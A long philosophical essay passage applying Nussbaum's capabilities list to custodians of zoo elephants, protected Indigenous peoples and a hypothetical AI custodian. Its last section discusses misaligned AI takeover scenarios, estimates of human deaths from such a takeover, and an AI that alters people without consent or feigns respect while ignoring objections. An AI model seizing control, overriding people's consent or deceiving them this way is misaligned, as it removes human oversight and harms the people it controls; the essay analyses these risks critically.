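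Jenny Gray, a former head of Zoos Victoria in Australia, defends modern zoos in *Zoo Ethics* (2017). She argues that a zoo can be ethical if it gives its animals good lives and makes a real contribution to conservation. She and Nussbaum could agree about many small animals. But welfare and conservation are separate requirements, and a zoo's defenders may be tempted to excuse poor welfare when the zoo succeeds at conservation. Nussbaum rejects this because she doesn't allow one capability to be traded for another within an animal's life, or one animal to be used as a means to benefit others.

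Alasdair Cochrane makes a deeper objection in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009). He holds that liberty matters in itself to beings who can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. Confining most humans therefore wrongs them, even in pleasant surroundings. He thinks most animals lack this ability, so liberty matters to them only as a means of avoiding suffering and meeting their other needs. On this view, a zoo that meets those needs does nothing wrong by confining them.

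The Nonhuman Rights Project's *A Brief in Support of Happy's Appeal* (2022), written by philosophers, disagrees. It argues that Happy has a basic interest in not being confined, and that the law should protect this interest as it does in humans.

An elephant probably has no theory of the good life, as Cochrane argues, but she may still decide whether to follow an old route or spend the day with a sister. Nussbaum's list can include these decisions under practical reason without implying that elephants reflect on them as humans do. For a fish with few plans, Cochrane's view and Nussbaum's may lead to the same policy.

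Even if liberty matters to animals only because it is useful to them, it may be useful in ways that a keeper can't predict. An elephant that can walk away from a companion doesn't need her keeper to notice that the two don't get along. A zoo that relies on Cochrane's argument therefore has to know a great deal about what its animals need, and zoos have often been wrong about what elephants need.

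### Whether saving a species excuses a failed audit

Jamieson asks whether confining a few mountain gorillas is better than letting the species die out. He worries that zoos sacrifice individual animals for the sake of their species, or "the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla". Nussbaum shares this worry because she thinks only individuals can suffer injustice. But a breeding programme may help individuals too, so it matters which individuals it helps.

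Elephants not yet conceived have no claim to be born, but living wild elephants do have claims, and captive-bred elephants might help them by joining herds that have become too small for a normal social life. A breeding programme that returns animals to the wild is therefore much easier to justify than one that only supplies zoos.

Jamieson accepts that breeding in captivity saved Père David's deer, the Mongolian wild horse and the European bison. The record for elephants is poor. Clubb and colleagues estimated that Europe's zoo elephants would decline by about 10% a year in the long term if zoos relied on their own births and conditions didn't change. At that rate, a population halves in under seven years. Better survival since then may have slowed the decline. Species Unite also says that no elephant born in a North American zoo has ever gone to live in the wild.

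A zoo might reply that elephants attract visitors, whose money protects wild elephants. This could be true, and the wild elephants would gain a great deal. But the zoo would be confining one elephant for the sake of another's freedom, and it could raise money in other ways. Jamieson also points out that serious breeding programmes often happen in remote centres that the public never sees, so the needs of a species give little reason to put it on show.

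Captivity may still sometimes be the only way to keep a species' wild groups going. In her reply to Link, Nussbaum says that people facing such a conflict should first ask whether every available option involves doing wrong. If so, they should choose the least harmful one, accept that they have still wronged somebody, and try to change conditions so that nobody faces the same choice again. Her example is Agamemnon, who had to kill his daughter or lose his army. Killing her was still wrong, even if the alternative was worse.

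By this reasoning, saving a species can sometimes justify a programme whose animals fall below a threshold, but it can't change the animals' scores. The zoo would owe them the best lives it could give them and should be restoring habitat so that the programme can end. A programme that has run for fifty years with no plan for release would be hard to defend.

If releasing its animals would kill them, a zoo can stop breeding them and acquiring more while it improves the lives of those it has. Born Free recommends this for Britain's elephants. The Bronx Zoo announced in 2006 that it would acquire no more elephants, which left Happy and Patty as its last two. A zoo that does this should be ready to move its last elephants to a larger herd so they don't end up alone.

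### Captive elephants in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to move Happy, a zoo elephant, to a sanctuary. It relied on habeas corpus, a procedure that lets people challenge their detention. The New Yorker reported that nobody had accused the zoo of breaking animal welfare law, which does not prohibit keeping an elephant in a pen a fifth the size of a city block. Most elephants in American zoos had lived in half as much space.

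Nussbaum supported the petition in the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Martha C. Nussbaum in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2021), although she rejects Steven Wise's argument from animals' likeness to humans. She argued that the law fails to respect each species' own capabilities. In her view, cruelty laws forbid deliberately causing some kinds of suffering but do not address what captivity and solitude do to an elephant like Happy.

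In 2022, New York's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. The Nonhuman Rights Project then brought a similar case for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in January 2025, ruling that an elephant is not a "person" under the state's habeas corpus statute. The judges said their decision didn't depend on how they regarded the elephants.

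Both courts were deciding who may use habeas corpus, and neither found that the elephants were living well, so a zoo can't cite the rulings as evidence that it has passed. But the rulings matter for control over the environment, which for Nussbaum includes having a guardian who can go to court. In New York and Colorado, an elephant's guardian can't use habeas corpus to challenge her confinement, however bad her situation is for an elephant.

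Courts elsewhere have been more receptive. In 2020, the Islamabad High Court ordered the transfer of Kaavan, an elephant living alone in the city's zoo, and he went to a sanctuary in Cambodia. The court held that animals have a right to an environment that meets their behavioural, social and physical needs, which is close to Nussbaum's position. Legislators can also act without deciding whether an elephant is a person. In 2023, Ojai, California, passed an ordinance recognising elephants' right to bodily liberty, though it was mostly symbolic because the city had no elephants.

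### What a welfare score would miss

A good welfare score already covers much of the list. Veterinarians can measure weight, foot disease and stress hormones, and many welfare scientists now also ask whether an animal has choices. ZSL acknowledges that long life is only one part of welfare and that elephants need opportunities to explore and socialise. An assessor wouldn't need Nussbaum's list to find most of what went wrong in zoos in the past, such as calf deaths.

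The two methods can give different results when an animal is doing well by every measure of how it feels. Suppose two elephants have healthy feet, normal hormone levels and three companions each, and neither sways or paces. One lives in a zoo that may send her away next month to breed. The other lives in a sanctuary that has given up the right to move her unless an independent guardian agrees that it would be good for her. Neither elephant knows about these arrangements, so their welfare scores today are the same. The second elephant does better on Nussbaum's list because she has more control over her environment and her companionship is more secure.

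Someone who cares only about feelings could predict that the first elephant will suffer later and rate her life lower for that. But if the transfer never happens, they would have to say that the risk made no difference to her life. An assessor using the list would still record that she kept her companions all those years only because the zoo chose to let her.

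## Testing the list on peoples living under protection

In September 1906, the Bronx Zoo put Ota Benga, a young Mbuti man from the Congo, on show in its monkey house with an orangutan. Black ministers in New York protested, and the zoo ended the exhibit within weeks. Benga killed himself in 1916. Zoos and fairs in Europe had been exhibiting Sámi, Inuit and African people since the 1870s, and the Brussels World's Fair still had a "Congolese village" in 1958.

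The organisers of these shows often presented them as lessons in how far each people had risen above the animals. The test judges custodians and never ranks peoples, though moving from captive elephants to peoples under protection could look like the same kind of ranking. The two cases share only a custodian with great power over how others live. People can also provide evidence that elephants can't, because they can say what they want, negotiate for it and turn down what a custodian offers.

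### Self-government and suicide in British Columbia

First Nations in British Columbia provide some of the most detailed data on what happens when a people regains control of its own affairs. First Nations are Indigenous peoples in Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. Canadian governments tried for generations to eradicate their cultures, and in the 1960s took large numbers of children from their parents. Many bands, which are local communities recognised by Canadian law, have since tried to regain control, with varying success.

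*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) compares youth suicide in 196 bands in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. The rate among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000 a year, against 24 for all young people in the province. But 111 of the bands had no youth suicides.

Chandler and Lalonde looked for six signs that a band was rebuilding its culture or its control over its own affairs. The signs were early claims to traditional land, a measure of self-government, a building for cultural activities, and some control over schools, over health care, and over police and fire services. Bands with none of these signs had a youth suicide rate of 137.5 per 100,000, while bands with all six had no youth suicides. The difference in rates was largest for self-government (18 per 100,000 in bands that had it, 121 in those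 that didn't) and smallest for control over police and fire services (99 against 124).

These rates come from small numbers of deaths. Only 2,201 young people lived in self-governing bands, so 18 per 100,000 works out at two deaths over the five years that Chandler and Lalonde used to calculate their rates. At the other bands' rate there would have been about 13. Suicides in small communities often come in clusters, so chance could account for more of this large gap than a simple calculation suggests. The highest rate for any band was 3,636 per 100,000, which two deaths among eleven young people would produce.

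Chandler and Lalonde's follow-up, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, covers 1993 to 2000 and adds two markers: a majority of women on the band council, and local control of child and family services. Each of the eight markers was associated with a lower suicide rate, and the rate was zero in bands that had all eight. Most bands that had no youth suicides in the earlier period had none in this one either, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

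The original figures contradict the follow-up's claim that more than 90% of the earlier youth suicides occurred in fewer than 10% of the bands. There were 97 deaths, and 85 bands had at least one each, so the 19 worst-hit bands had at most 31. The deaths must have been much more widely spread than claimed, though the link between markers and suicide doesn't depend on that claim.

### Whether control matters apart from provision

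Chandler and Lalonde tested whether poverty explained the differences in suicide rates between bands, using six measures that included unemployment, crowding and education. The correlation between poverty and suicide was 0.11 and not statistically significant. This result does not support a custodian's hope that good housing and a steady income would do as much for a people as running its own affairs.

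Money may still matter a great deal. Nearly all the bands were poor, so comparing them can't show what would happen if they were well off. Chandler and Lalonde call large-scale economic reform "almost guaranteed to work" against suicide, though they doubt that politicians would attempt it.

There is also better evidence that money helps. In 1996, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina opened a casino and began paying each member a share of the profits. The psychiatric epidemiologist Jane Costello and her colleagues were already studying local children, and in 2003 they reported that behavioural problems had fallen among those whose families the payments had lifted out of poverty. Anxiety and depression changed little. Even here, provision is hard to separate from control, because the Cherokee owned the casino and decided how to use the profits.

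Cause and effect could also run the other way in British Columbia. A band in good shape has more people to spare for years of negotiation, and a government may hand over services more readily where there are fewer problems. Bands without suicides did have slightly fewer children in care (1.1% against 1.4%). Self-government also never occurred without other markers, so nobody can isolate its effect from these data. Chandler and Lalonde accept that an unknown third factor might explain both the markers and the suicide rates.

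Chandler and Lalonde explain their results by identity rather than control. In earlier studies, they asked adolescents what made them the same person despite how they had changed. Most suicidal adolescents could not give an answer, while other psychiatric patients of the same age could. Chandler and Lalonde think this question is harder for young people to answer when their community is cut off from its past and future. But of the original six markers, only the cultural building is directly about culture, and it had one of the weaker associations with suicide. The other five are about land, law and public services, so control explains the results at least as well.

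Culture may matter too. In a 2007 study with Darcy Hallett, they found that youth suicide rates were about six times as high in bands where fewer than half the members could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. Neither explanation fits Nunavut very well. Most people in this northern Canadian territory are Inuit, and many speak Inuktitut. The territory has had its own government since 1999, yet its suicide rate has remained several times the national average. A defender of the control explanation could point out that Nunavut depends on the federal government for most of its budget, and that a new legislature can't quickly undo the effects of forced resettlement and residential schools.

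This evidence gives a custodian good reason not to assume that providing for people can replace giving them control, but it isn't enough to predict how many lives a transfer of power would save. Nussbaum's requirement doesn't depend on how many, because she lists control over one's environment separately from life and health. A custodian would owe people a say in how they live even if it made them no healthier.

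### Self-government and prosperity in American Indian nations

The sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt began studying American Indian reservations in the 1980s to find out why some prospered while others with similar or better resources stayed poor. They concluded that natural resources and schooling do little good unless a nation makes its own major decisions and has capable institutions, such as courts that politicians can't overrule. One reason self-government matters is that federal officials who mismanage a reservation's forest don't have to live with the results. Matthew Krepps and Richard Caves studied 75 tribes with timber and found that as tribal workers replaced federal ones, the tribes' forestry became more productive and their timber sold for better prices.

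Cornell and Kalt add that institutions have to match a people's own ideas about who may use power, and how. In the 1930s, the federal government encouraged many nations to adopt similar constitutions, often with a strong elected leader. Cornell and Kalt argue that this form of government suited Apache communities, which had a tradition of strong leaders, much better than the Oglala Lakota at Pine Ridge, who traditionally divided power among several groups. Pine Ridge has remained one of the poorest reservations in the country.

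These comparisons have the same weakness as the Canadian ones, because prosperous nations may find it easier to win control. It is also easy to decide that an institution matched a culture after seeing that it worked. And less tribal control can go with more growth. The economists Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker reported in 2008 that incomes had grown faster on reservations where state courts had jurisdiction, perhaps because outside investors trusted those courts more to enforce contracts.

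Christian Dippel (2014) studied reservations where the government had forced together bands that used to govern themselves separately. These reservations are about 30% poorer today than others, and most of the gap opened up after tribal governments gained more power in the 1980s. So a custodian can fail a people by giving power to a group that the custodian put together. The people who will govern need to choose whom they govern with.

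The Australian scholar Martin Mowbray objects that emphasising good local governance lets the state blame communities for their poverty while spending less on them. Governments could use Cornell and Kalt's work this way. But Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs forbids it, because a custodian who hands over a village's clinic without the money to run it has given the villagers more control by cutting their health care.

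### The Sentinelese and the Jarawa

Two neighbouring peoples in the Andaman Islands, an Indian territory in the Bay of Bengal, live under very different forms of protection. The Sentinelese live alone on North Sentinel, a forested island about 10 kilometres wide, and nobody outside it speaks their language. The Jarawa live in a reserve on the main islands, and a public road runs through it.

A 1956 regulation bars outsiders from North Sentinel. The authorities call their policy "eyes on, hands off" and keep boats at least five kilometres away. According to Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*, the government puts the population at 50. Experts quoted in Gazeta's *Como vive a tribo isolada que um turista americano tentou contatar* put it at 50 to 200.

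The Sentinelese have good reasons to keep outsiders away. In 1880, a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from their island. The couple soon fell ill and died, and Portman sent the children back with presents. On other Andaman islands, diseases that outsiders brought helped reduce the population of the Great Andamanese peoples by as much as 99%, according to the campaign group Survival International.

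Indian officials visited North Sentinel occasionally until 2004. The anthropologist Anstice Justin, who went more than 30 times, says in Boursorama's *Inde* that on his first visit the islanders gestured to his team to leave its coconuts some way off, and collected them once the visitors were back in their boat. In 2018, islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally, and the authorities did not prosecute them. Another American landed for five minutes in 2025 to make a video and left a can of Diet Coke on the beach. A court fined him and he spent 25 days in jail. In February 2026, police arrested two fishermen in the waters around the island.

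The Jarawa also kept outsiders away, often with arrows, until the late 1990s. By then the government had built the Andaman Trunk Road through their forest. After some of them began visiting nearby settlements, measles broke out in 1999. In 2002, India's Supreme Court ordered the government to close the road inside the reserve, but it stayed open and became a tourist attraction. In 2012, *The Observer* published a video of Jarawa women dancing for tourists in return for food. A boat service meant to take tourists off the road began in 2017, but traffic has continued and the government has been upgrading the road.

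The Jarawa's preservation looks less successful when judged by the five capabilities most at risk than by population growth alone. The census counted 240 Jarawa in 2001 and 380 in 2011, and recent press reports put the number above 600.

| Capability | Sentinelese | Jarawa |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily integrity | Passes on most outside interference, though some intruders get through. No score for violence among islanders. | Fails. Outsiders bring disease, and a Jarawa man said in 2014 that poachers sexually exploited young women. |
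| Affiliation | They live together in large huts, but nobody knows who has equal standing. No score. | Fails on dignity, because tourists treat them as exhibits. |
| Play | No score. | Too little evidence. Dancing for food doesn't count. |
| Practical reason | Passes on refusing visitors. No score for what each islander can plan or question. | Mixed. They can learn more about life outside, but nobody asked them about the road. |
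| Control over one's environment | Passes on daily life. Fails on security, because the state could change its policy without hearing from them. | Fails. The road stayed open against a court order. |

The Jarawa have gained some formal control. In January 2025, officials gave voter cards to 19 of them, but 19 votes among some 300,000 are too few to get a road closed. The power to decide who enters the reserve would benefit them more.

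### Whether leaving people alone can pass

The scores for the Sentinelese are blank for a different reason than those for frozen embryos. The people on the island may be doing well or badly, but an assessor can't find out without going there, and they have made it clear that they don't want visitors. Interviewing them about how much control they have over their lives would override their decision to refuse visitors, which is one of the most important kinds of control they have. It seems better to leave those scores blank and judge what the custodian does, such as how well it keeps poachers out.

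Nussbaum's list creates a problem even for a custodian who protects a people perfectly. It requires an education that includes literacy, and health care that can prevent early death. A Sentinelese child presumably has neither. Adults may refuse contact for themselves, but Nussbaum doesn't let parents' wishes settle what a child is owed, and this child will never hear about the alternatives. If an Indian state treated a mainland village this way, she would call it a grave injustice.

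The best reply is that contact could easily kill the child, given what happened to the Great Andamanese. A custodian who landed to provide schooling, which falls under the fourth item on the list, would be risking the child's life, which is the first. This reply depends on the danger of disease. If doctors could remove that danger, the islanders' refusal would still count for a great deal, but the custodian would have a stronger reason to tell them what it could offer, though it would have to find a way to do so without landing uninvited.

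Justin thinks the present policy can't last. The island is now only two hours by boat from a city of more than 100,000 people, and he argues that organised contact would protect the Sentinelese from less careful visitors. He is right that isolation is getting harder to enforce. But the danger he describes comes from outsiders, so the custodian should first try to restrain them with better patrols and heavier penalties. Even gradual contact could also bring an infection to the island.

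Leaving people alone is only good protection if they want it. In 1980, a state government barred outsiders from Abujhmad, a forested region of central India where Maoist insurgents had taken refuge, and the ban lasted until 2009. Sharma's *A forest in wait* reports that residents still had to cross a river in leaky wooden boats to reach a market, and that the monsoon stopped them from crossing for five months of the year. They had asked for a bridge for years. They eventually got a boat, which was paid for out of a village council's funds and fell apart within a season. Fear of the insurgents also kept people away, so the ban doesn't account for all of the region's isolation. But the residents' repeated requests for a bridge make it hard to call this respect for their independence.

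People in isolation may also change their minds. Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, about 20 Awá people living in voluntary isolation in north-eastern Brazil approached a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people. They might have wanted contact, or something might have driven them out of the forest. A custodian should keep vaccinated medical staff and interpreters ready for either possibility, and should let the group go back if it wants to. Without these preparations, a group that wants contact must risk an epidemic to get it.

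A custodian can also protect one people while threatening another. Khandekar and Nair (2026), in *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers*, report that India is spending $9 billion on a port, an airport and a city on Great Nicobar, further south in the same territory. The Shompen, many of whom avoid outsiders, live there. Manish Chandi, a researcher who worked for decades with the islands' peoples, says in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that the project overlaps with the Shompen's homes and foraging grounds, and that they have not consented to it. India is also the custodian of the Sentinelese, whose island may be safe partly because nobody has yet wanted to build a port there.

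### The UN Declaration as a rival list

Nussbaum wrote her list alone, whereas Indigenous representatives helped draft the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for more than twenty years. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose governments had dispossessed their large Indigenous populations, voted against it. All four later endorsed it. The Declaration isn't a binding treaty, but British Columbia passed a law in 2019 to bring its laws into line with it.

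The Declaration describes its rights as minimum standards for the "survival, dignity and well-being" of Indigenous peoples, so it is a list of thresholds much like Nussbaum's. Both lists protect life, bodily integrity, health, education and political participation, and both forbid discrimination. The Declaration also covers some of what Nussbaum calls play, because it protects traditional sports and games.

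The main difference is that Nussbaum gives every capability to individuals, while the Declaration gives many of its rights to peoples. Article 3 gives them self-determination, and Article 4 adds autonomy in their internal affairs. Article 8 protects both peoples and individuals from forced assimilation. A state must also consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before it approves projects that affect their land. Whether this gives them a veto is still disputed.

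A custodian would violate these articles if it broke up a people that wanted to stay together, even if it gave every member a good school, a job and a vote. An assessor using Nussbaum's list could record much of the loss person by person, but might not think to look for it. The Declaration also requires redress for land that states have already taken, but a survey of what people can do today might miss the theft.

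Nussbaum's list is better than the Declaration for finding problems inside a people, such as leaders who give women no say. Most of the Declaration's articles set out how states should treat peoples, and an inspector who checked only those might never speak to the women. The Declaration does, however, guarantee its rights equally to men and women, and it limits them by reference to human rights.

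The Declaration is also not entirely the protected peoples' own list. States had the final vote, and late in the process they added language protecting their territorial integrity, which makes secession harder to claim. Nobody from North Sentinel took part, and the islanders almost certainly don't know the Declaration exists. Still, Indigenous representatives who had experienced forced assimilation were much better placed than a philosopher or a government to say what people lose through it.

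Someone judging a custodian could use the Declaration to decide what needs a people's agreement, and Nussbaum's list to check how each member is living. For the Jarawa, officials would ask the community in its own language what should happen to the road, and accept a decision to close it. They would also ask women and young people separately what they want. Officials who took only one of these steps might close a road that many Jarawa use to reach a hospital, or keep it open because a few men profit from the traffic.

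## Judging bodily integrity, affiliation and play under an AI custodian

If India treats the Jarawa badly, courts, journalists and other governments can criticise it. An AI system with power over all of humanity would have no outsiders to answer to. No such system exists to study, so anyone applying the capabilities list to one has to use thought experiments.

The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve futures for humanity and advanced AI. They aren't forecasts. Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that people should think about what kind of future they want, because otherwise they are less likely to get it. Three of the twelve, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, have an AI that could count as a custodian:

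- The zookeeper is an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans around. They feel like zoo animals and are miserable about it.
- The benevolent dictator runs society openly and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In the book, it divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as art, religion or gaming, and people can move between them. Everyone has to wear a bracelet that lets the AI watch them, sedate them or even kill them.
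- The protector god knows and controls almost everything but stays hidden. It makes people happier only in ways that leave them feeling in charge of their own lives, and many of them doubt that it exists.

In a 2026 essay, the economist Jakub Growiec considers a more ambitious custodian, an AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this term for roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Growiec thinks this is the only good way for people to live with a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, but he can't describe how to achieve it. He also suspects that better-informed people would still refuse to give up control. If so, an AI that took control for their own good would act against the wishes it was meant to serve.

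### Whether an AI would keep humans at all

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether an AI that seized power would leave anyone alive to look after. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources. It would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which he thinks would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. The AI might therefore keep people alive if it had even a slight wish to, or as part of a trade with someone else who cared about them, such as an alien civilisation. He calls the topic very speculative, but guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people in expectation.

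John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that an indifferent AI could gain from killing people by using the energy stored in living things. Sparing people would take few resources, but that wouldn't matter to an AI that had no wish to spare them.

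Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would preserve people as conservationists preserve nature. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they point out that people protect pandas much more eagerly than giant earwigs, and might want to change parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI with a similar drive might breed humans without music or loneliness. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues, more hopefully, that a superintelligence that preserved humanity at all could do so as well as the resources it set aside allowed. It probably could, but it could be extremely good at preserving something other than what people value about their lives.

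The kinds of survival that require the fewest resources could be very bad. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and put the survivors in a shelter. This would count as a success if we judged preservation only by the number of people alive.

### Bodily integrity

To meet the standard for bodily integrity, a custodian has to let each person move freely from place to place, keep them safe from violence and leave them choices about sex and having children. Nussbaum's *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (2007) specifically mentions sexual assault and domestic violence. A powerful AI could do better here than any government has. It could notice an attack in any home and send help within seconds, and it could offer everyone free transport.

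A custodian could also stop nearly all violence by keeping everyone in separate rooms, so an assessor has to check movement and safety together. The assessor also has to count the custodian among the possible attackers. The benevolent dictator may protect people from one another, but it can kill any of them through the device they wear. Police officers carry weapons too, but unlike the dictator, they can be tried in court for misusing them.

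A custodian can easily fake free movement if nobody tests the boundary. For example, people might never leave a valley because the custodian has put everything they enjoy inside it and made the roads out dull and slow. To find out whether they could leave, the assessor would have to ask some of them to go somewhere the custodian would rather they didn't.

Population caps are harder to judge, because some limit is eventually unavoidable. A population that doubles every 50 years grows about a billionfold in 1,500 years, and even a very rich custodian would run out of room. But if the custodian could easily support a hundred times as many people, it can't use scarcity to justify a cap, as the manager of a small reserve can.

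A population cap can also turn success on one capability into failure on another. Suppose an AI holds the population at 10 million. If people live for 80 years, about 125,000 die each year, leaving room for as many births. If medicine extends their lives to 1,000 years, there is room for only 10,000 births a year, and if nobody dies, nobody can have a child. The custodian would then have a perfect record on life but would have left people no reproductive choice. Some people might accept this, but the custodian should let them choose between more crowding, shorter lives and fewer children. It should never enforce the result by sterilising anyone against their will, even painlessly.

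Managed breeding is a clearer failure. Zoos choose mates for their elephants, and an AI could do this to people without any force, by arranging for chosen couples to meet at the right moment and keeping other possible partners apart. This would be a failure even if many of the couples were very happy, because people who don't know they are in a breeding programme can't refuse to take part. Influence alone can't be enough to fail a custodian, since matchmakers have influenced marriages for centuries, but someone who knows about a matchmaker can ignore her.

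Medical alteration can violate bodily integrity even if it doesn't hurt. Nussbaum thinks declawing a cat wrongs it even when the procedure is painless, and a custodian that removed people's capacity for anger while they slept would wrong them in much the same way. Greenblatt goes further, counting as dead in his estimate of takeover deaths anyone whom an AI turns into an extremely different person without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brain so that they approve of it.

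Alterations that help people are more difficult to judge. Suppose the custodian adds a harmless compound to the water and nobody gets cancer any more. Everyone can now do more, and few people would want to reverse it, but they could still object that nobody asked them. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because waiting could be fatal, but an AI that can talk to everyone at once will rarely have that excuse. To respect bodily integrity, it should ask first and make sure that people who refuse lose nothing except the treatment.

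An AI custodian can't ask an embryo whether it wants to be altered, so the assessor has to judge an alteration by what it will let the child do. Curing a fatal disease before birth gives her more choices, while removing any wish to travel gives her fewer, even if she never complains. Parents should normally make these decisions. If the AI makes them for a whole generation and gets one wrong, there may be no unaltered people of the same age to show what the others have lost.

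Loneliness is painful, but it also makes people look for company. If a custodian removed people's capacity for loneliness to spare them the pain, everyone would report no loneliness on a questionnaire, even if they never saw another person.

### Whether artificial companions are enough

Nussbaum divides affiliation into two parts. The first is being able to live with and towards others, which includes showing concern for other human beings and imagining their situation. A custodian passes if everyone has a real opportunity to find friends, partners or a community, and to leave them. An AI could help a great deal by translating between languages, introducing people who share rare interests and giving parents more free time. It could also give everyone an artificial companion that was always kind and available, which might be much easier than helping people get along with each other.

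Researchers have begun to study what existing chatbots do for lonely people. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned first-semester university students to do one of three things daily for two weeks: text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a single sentence in a journal. The study had 296 students, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

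*Can AI fix loneliness?* in The Indian Express reports that loneliness fell by 9% among the students who texted a person and by 2% in each of the other groups, including the one that texted a chatbot. The difference probably wasn't due to how much the students wrote, because both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day. The chatbot may have helped less because it gave students no chance to care for someone in return, which is also part of affiliation on Nussbaum's list.

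*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who chatted every day with Replika, a popular AI companion, with people who played word games. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships with other humans, so it didn't help people or do the harm that many fear.

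In the largest of these experiments, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who gave them up for longer became less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants had been using AI mainly for productivity rather than company, and some said that without it they had asked other people for help. An AI custodian could therefore reduce people's contact with one another by giving them help they would otherwise seek from other people.

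Some other evidence is weaker on cause and effect. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. In the study, heavy use went with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, but people who already feel bad may simply use chatbots more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people were less lonely just after talking to a companion than just before. This doesn't contradict the two trials that found no lasting benefit, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an hour without changing how lonely they are a month later.

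These studies settle very little about an AI custodian. They lasted only a few weeks, and the participants lived among other people they could turn to. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model now well out of date, and a superintelligence could presumably design much better company. The studies also measured how lonely people felt. If a future companion cured loneliness completely, its users might have no reason to keep up their human friendships, and a loneliness questionnaire would not show the loss.

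Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley as saying that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person because "in the end, there's nothing there". His objection might apply to better companions too. A better chatbot might well give people that sense, but if Epley is right that nobody is there, its users would be wrong about being known, and their concern for it would do nobody any good.

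If an artificial companion is sentient, it could be a real friend. It would also have claims of its own, and a custodian that built it to adore one person and never leave might be wronging it. Even a sentient companion wouldn't be enough for Nussbaum's list, which refers specifically to other human beings. Artificial companions could be a good addition to someone's social life, but the custodian would still have to make sure human company was available.

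Not everyone has to want human company. Someone who could easily see friends but prefers to spend the evening with a machine still has the capability for affiliation. But her friends lose a little of theirs, and if nearly everyone makes the same choice, the few who want human company may not find any. A custodian that supplied the machine companions would be partly responsible for this, much as it would be for a language's decline if it paid the speakers to use a different one.

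An assessor could adapt Zhao and colleagues' experiment by switching off the companions for a few months and observing whether people found company in one another. This would work better with whole towns than with scattered individuals, because a person looking for company won't find much if her neighbours are all at home with their machines.

### Whether a kept people can have equal worth

The second part of affiliation is having the social bases of self-respect and being treated as equal in worth to others. Nussbaum's examples are rules against discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and caste. A powerful AI could enforce these rules very well. But a custodian that treated every human as a zoo exhibit wouldn't be discriminating between them, so an assessor also has to consider how the custodian itself treats people.

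In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's "eyeball test", which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye because none has to fear or flatter the others. Sparrow thinks people could never have this relationship with a superintelligence, since they wouldn't be its equals. They would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed.

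But an AI could be vastly more intelligent than people without thinking that their lives matter less. A surgeon knows far more than her patient and could easily kill him while he is unconscious, but she can still respect him as an equal. Nussbaum would say the same about a guardian and a person with a severe mental disability.

But the patient doesn't depend only on the surgeon's good character, because he can complain and a court can punish her. Under an all-powerful AI, people would have equal standing only as long as the AI chose to grant it. This seems to be the best part of Sparrow's argument. If people could hold the AI to its rules and remove it when it broke them, being in its care might be compatible with equal worth. Whether they could ever do this is a question of control over their environment, which is a separate capability on the list.

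Respect is also easy to imitate. An AI could speak humbly, ask people for advice and thank them warmly, then do what it would have done anyway. The assessor should therefore look for cases where the AI changed its plans because somebody objected.

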